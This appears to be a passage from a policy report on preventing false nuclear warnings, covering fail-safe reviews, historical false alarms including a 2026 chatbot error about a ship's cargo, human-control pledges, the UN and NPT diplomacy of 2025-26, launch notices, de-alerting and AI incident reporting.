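NORAD's officers knew about the danger of a shared test computer but lacked the money to remove it. A fail-safe review is supposed to find such weaknesses before they cause an accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review that aims to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

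Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led an independent review of US nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s. In December 2021, Congress ordered another, covering nuclear weapons, the attack warning system, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). ChatGPT appeared almost a year later, so lawmakers are unlikely to have had machine-written intelligence reports in mind.

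In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for "AI-informed" reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Williams argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, people remain central to decisions, and engineers can adequately test the technology. AI may have undermined all three assumptions. The people who build the leading models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

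Williams also wants reviewers to look well beyond nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), since AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. The ship report strengthens this argument, because a review limited to NC3 would not have examined the chatbot, whose mistake could have contributed to a crisis with a nuclear power.

A broad review is harder to finish, however. The workshop participants counted more than 200 programmes in American NC3, not including intelligence offices. Reviewers could make the task manageable by tracing how information moves instead of listing software. They might place a false report in an exercise archive, then record which offices repeat it, which ask for the evidence and how close it gets to a commander. This would identify the important routes without requiring anyone to understand every program.

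The workshop's report also recommends asking whether AI is needed at all. It reports no known American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with other ways to gain decision time. Changing doctrine so that leaders depend less on a prompt launch might give a president more time than any software could. Reviewers who considered only whether a proposed AI tool was safe would overlook that alternative.

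A review takes no time during a crisis because it is done beforehand, but it may take months or years, and its conclusions can go out of date quickly. A supplier may replace a language model several times before reviewers finish their report, so agencies would need to repeat the most important tests after each change. They would also need money for repairs, or the reviewers' findings could go unaddressed, as NORAD's request for a test computer did.

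### The six cases

The table applies these safeguards to six false alarms. "Did" means the safeguard helped people catch the error at the time. "Would have" means it was missing or unused but would probably have prevented or caught the error. These judgements were made in hindsight, and several are debatable.

| Safeguard | 1979 test data | 1980 faulty chip | 1983 sunlight | 1995 rocket | 2018 Hawaii | 2026 ship report |
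|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor or source | Did | Did | Would have, minutes later | Would have (Norway's letter) | Would have | Might have |
| Label and traceable claims | Would have | Would have | No | No | Might have | Would have |
| Person checks the evidence | Did | Did | Might have | Did | Would have | Did, at the last moment |
| Uncertainty and rival explanations | No | No | Might have | Might have | No | Might have |
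| Test data kept separate | Would have | Would have | No | No | Would have | No |
| Ready correction | No | No | No | No | Would have shortened it | No |
| Training and authority to doubt | Did | Did | Did | Unclear | Might have | Unclear |
| Independent review beforehand | Would have | Might have | Might have | Might have | Would have | Might have |

The 1980 entry for separate test data refers to NORAD's line tests, which looked like attack warnings with zeros in them. In 2018, a call back to Pacific Command would have exposed the error, because the officer believed the message had come from there.

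Checks by a person caught four of the six errors, more than any other safeguard in the table. In each of those cases somebody could look at the evidence underlying the report or at separate evidence: direct sensor data in 1979 and 1980, the rocket's path in 1995 and the original intelligence in 2026. In 1983, Petrov could not get visual confirmation either way and had to rely mostly on reasoning. These cases are the best historical argument for giving officers the raw evidence as well as a machine's account of it.

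Most of the technical measures would not have prevented the 1995 alarm, because even a perfectly sourced report would have described an unidentified rocket. An AI system that could search diplomatic mail might have found Norway's letter, but only if someone had put it where the system could read it.

The table includes no missed attacks because no nuclear attack has tested a warning system. If any of these warnings had been real, waiting for radar, asking a second officer or searching for the original intercept could have used up minutes that people needed to reach shelter or bombers needed to take off. Separating test data and preparing a correction would have caused no delay, so an agency can adopt those two safeguards without first deciding how likely an attack is.

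## Safeguards in law and between governments

A government can improve the checks on its own reports but cannot control those in another country's warning centre. Governments have therefore made public promises about AI and nuclear weapons. They also have older agreements to warn each other about missile launches. Most of the promises concern the decision to launch, and few would cover the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

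### Promises of human control

In June 2025, SIPRI reported that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over nuclear use. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* listed statements from seven, all but Israel and North Korea. The wording varies a good deal.

| Who and when | Operative words | Covers the warning? |
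|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes, through "informing" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| Pakistan, reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
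| China, November 2025 | Human beings "take the ultimate responsibility" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, through "informing" |

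The word "informing" matters most here, because a warning informs a decision. Shanahan notes that the 2022 statement does not mention AI. The State Department put almost the same sentence into the first draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The sentence returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

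Even this wording might not have covered the report about the Chinese ship, because nobody in the office would have described a cargo report as critical to a nuclear decision. The phrase "in the loop" is also unclear when applied to intelligence. The Pentagon defined it in 2012 for weapons, as a requirement that a person select and authorise each target. For a paragraph of intelligence, it could mean that somebody wrote the text, checked it against the evidence or merely pressed "send".

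American law is narrower than American policy. The clause in the defence act covers carrying out the president's decision, but not whatever informed that decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that welcomed the law, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the technology subordinate to human authority. This plan is consistent with every promise in the table.

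Russia objects to some terms that would make a promise more precise. In December 2024 it opposed using "meaningful human control", "traceability" and similar phrases in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The terms do lack clear definitions, and a vague term can let states claim compliance with almost anything. But traceability would let an officer follow a claim back to an intercept, so defining the word would be better than dropping it.

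Two proposals address the problem more directly. Shanahan wants American leaders to require people to disclose explicitly when they have used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear planning. A working paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, suggests that the nuclear powers jointly promise human control over decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use. A decision to board a Chinese ship might qualify, though governments would argue about where the chain of events leading to nuclear use begins.

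Messmer proposes extending the understanding between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states. Like the proposed Petrov's Law, this would prohibit a machine from launching by itself but wouldn't prevent a president from launching because of a false report. It is also uncertain how firmly the original understanding binds Biden's successor. After Donald Trump met Xi in May 2026, a reporter asked what Xi had committed to on nuclear weapons. Trump replied, "I don't want to say anybody committed", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

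### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

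*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, covers more of the warning stage than most national promises do. Its preamble expresses concern about distorted decision-making, shorter response times and hallucinations. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which normally include early warning. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding and does not mention intelligence offices outside NC3.

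In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. They also repeated their own promise about "informing and executing" decisions. The objection has some merit, because the only benefits the resolution describes are for disarmament, such as help in verifying it. It does not mention that software might recognise a faulty sensor. But this omission seems a weak reason to vote against a demand that they say they already meet.

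*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) suggests a more convincing reason. Even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, and the nuclear powers did not want other states to set them. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the states that voted no.

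Pakistan's objection deserves more attention than it received. Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks from AI outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose. A few months later, the ship report exposed the first of these gaps.

The United States also went from voting yes in 2024 to voting no in 2025 on a broader resolution about military AI, which was not limited to nuclear weapons. Its delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" of the technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

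### Two conferences in 2026

The next summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States had endorsed the 2024 blueprint less than 18 months earlier.

The NPT review conference that spring looked more promising at first. The opening draft of its final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that several delegations wanted the text to mention decisions on nuclear use explicitly. The Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea were among those that supported some version of the language.

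The language was gone by 21 May, the day before the conference ended. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the drafts and found only a general reference to discussing "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The same revision removed two measures that would have helped with false warnings from any source: keeping forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and agreeing to exchange notifications and data. Under the revised text, the nuclear powers would instead "explore voluntary measures".

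Accounts differ on who was responsible for deleting the reference to human control. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia called it unnecessary, but they blame the nuclear-armed states together for keeping the question open as a bargaining chip. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI wording. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, say the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments throughout the draft. Russia probably deleted the reference while the other four had little interest in keeping it.

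The conference failed anyway, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. The promise of human control had already disappeared by then, and a compromise on Iran would not have restored it. The next review conference is in 2031.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Governments had ways to explain alarming events to each other long before they argued about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It carried written messages, which gave both sides time to translate and consider them.

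In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. When test data appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979, Soviet leaders may have learned of it from newspapers. The promise arguably did not apply, because no sensor had detected anything. A government could make the same argument about a false report from a chatbot.

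Hotlines also work only if governments use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The 1988 launch notification agreement works better because it doesn't require anyone to make a difficult decision in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range missile launched from land or a submarine. An officer who sees a launch can compare it with the notice. Russia and China have a similar agreement, and India and Pakistan notify each other of planned ballistic missile tests.

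The more reliable launch notices are, the more alarming a missing one becomes, as the lost letter about the Norwegian rocket illustrates. Suppose officers put the chance that a detected launch is an attack at 1 per cent, and states announce 95 per cent of their harmless launches. An attack is then 20 times as likely as a harmless launch to arrive without a notice. If the officers find no notice, the chance of an attack rises to about 17 per cent. The receiving government therefore has to make sure that its radar crews get the notices. A matching notice cannot prove that a launch is harmless, because an attacker could announce a false test.

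In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side with information from both countries' warning systems. Officers from the two countries had tried this in Colorado over the previous New Year, when governments feared that computers would mishandle the change of date to 2000. The Moscow centre never opened. The two sides argued over taxes and legal liability, and then their relations worsened.

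Such a centre could have helped in a case like the 1983 false alarm, because an American officer there could have told a Soviet colleague that no missiles had left Montana. The Soviet officer would have had good reason to doubt this, since an American would say the same during a real attack. The centre might have helped more on ordinary days, when officers could have learned how the other side's sensors behave and which faults are common. A shared display would need to show sensor tracks as well as conclusions, or one country's software could pass its mistakes to the other.

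### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) notes that this left no legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear powers on the size or deployment of their arsenals. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year. An early draft at the NPT conference asked both countries to do so voluntarily, but the later drafts left this out.

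The 1988 notification agreement did not expire with the treaty, which did not govern early warning. The treaty helped protect against false reports less directly. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged data on their missiles and notified each other of many changes. Analysts could then compare an intelligence report of unusual activity at a base with what the other government had declared.

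Much of this had ended before 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The expiry therefore mostly made an existing loss permanent. Analysts now rely more on satellite images and intercepts to judge what is normal, and militaries increasingly use AI to interpret both.

Talks on a replacement have made little visible progress. The Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* reports that the five recognised nuclear powers met in Casablanca before the review conference but were unlikely to issue a joint statement.

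### Ending launch on warning

Unlike these measures, a decision not to launch on warning would give a president more time after a missile warning arrives. If leaders waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, they would learn within about half an hour that a report of approaching missiles was false, because nothing would have landed. This would be true whether sunlight, a faulty chip or a language model had caused the error.

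A president could remove the option of launching on warning from war plans and leave the missiles as they are. Alternatively, a government could make its missiles physically slower to launch, for example by removing warheads or setting safety switches in the silos. President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert in 1991, so the physical measures are practical. In 2015, a Global Zero commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed that the United States and Russia slow their forces in stages until a launch needed at least a day of preparation.

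Supporters of launch on warning reply that an enemy might be tempted to attack missiles it knew would stay in their silos. They also worry that a first strike could kill the president or cut communications before anyone ordered retaliation. If both sides' missiles took longer to launch, each side might also hurry to make them ready again in a crisis, and the other might mistake this for preparation to attack.

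For the United States, the fear of losing the silos seems the weaker part of this case. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 400 or so American land-based missiles would use about 800 warheads and still face the submarines. Russia and China depend more on land-based missiles and have more reason to worry. However, Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably find submarines at sea would reduce confidence in retaliation. That would make the American land-based missiles seem more important.

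Physical measures are easier to verify, but they are less stable in a crisis because they could lead to a race to restore readiness. Changing only the plans would avoid that danger because there would be nothing to restore. But other governments would find the change nearly impossible to verify, so they would have little reason to relax their own forces. The change would still make the United States less likely to launch because of a false alarm, whether or not Russia believed the promise.

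Waiting for an explosion would not help against every false report. If an intelligence report warned that an enemy would strike next week, a day without an attack would not disprove it, and a frightened leader might attack first. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first addresses this danger more directly. China has such a policy and has proposed a multilateral treaty on it. An NPT draft called on states to adopt the policy, but the United States and Russia opposed that paragraph. Other states would find the promise hard to verify because it concerns what a leader would do in the future.

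### Checking the promises

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily confirm that a government has kept a program out of its warning system. Satellites cannot detect software, and an agency could reinstall it soon after the inspectors left. Governments also have good reason to keep outsiders away from NC3, because a visitor might learn how to disable it. The Arms Control Association finds no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. Mennesson and Harjani point out that states have not even agreed on what counts as control or oversight.

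A promise that a person must carry out the launch is the easiest of these to demonstrate. A state could let observers watch an exercise in which crews have to turn keys or enter codes by hand. This would show that the procedure exists, but not that it is the only way to launch.

A government would find it hard to prove to other countries that a person has checked every warning. Foreign inspectors would need to see the intelligence behind each warning, which no government would allow. In the United States, inspectors general and congressional committees could do some of this work because they can see secret files. The government could publish its rules for AI-written reports and let these watchdogs publish how often offices broke them. Russia and China might not trust the results, but they would have more evidence than a statement that humans are involved. Neither country has comparably independent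 watchdogs, so the United States would get less in return.

The last NPT drafts included a modest step in this direction. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers would have taken questions about its national report at a session, and other states could have sent questions in advance. A diplomat could have asked whether "informing" a decision includes an intelligence summary. The proposal failed with the rest of the document.

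Launch notices are far easier to check, because satellites can detect whether a missile flew when and where the notice predicted. Inspectors could also confirm that a sample of silos held no warheads. States can trust these older measures largely because they deal with physical objects.

### Reporting AI incidents

States could also tell each other when AI has caused a dangerous mistake. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Under the 1972 agreement, the two navies follow rules when their ships and aircraft meet, and their officers hold regular talks about incidents. Another possible model is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated after the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl disaster. It requires states to give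 prompt notice when radiation may cross a border.

An AI agreement would need two kinds of report. The first would be an urgent message explaining something the other side could already see, such as aircraft that took off because of an intelligence report their government later withdrew. The 1971 promise could provide a basis for these messages if the United States and Russia extended it from objects detected by sensors to false warnings from software. The second would be a slower report, perhaps once a year, describing what had gone wrong and how the agency had fixed it, so that other countries could look for the same fault in their own systems.

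States have strong reasons not to tell each other about false reports. Telling China about the false cargo report would have revealed that the United States was intercepting communications about the ship and that its analysts had trusted a chatbot. An enemy might also learn how to cause the same error deliberately. A government could also falsely blame AI for a deliberate provocation.

The urgent message would be more believable if the sender also did something visible, such as recalling the aircraft. The yearly reports could begin with incidents that reveal little, such as a public alert sent in error or a drone that crossed a border. Officers who had exchanged a few of these reports would at least know whom to call about a more serious incident.
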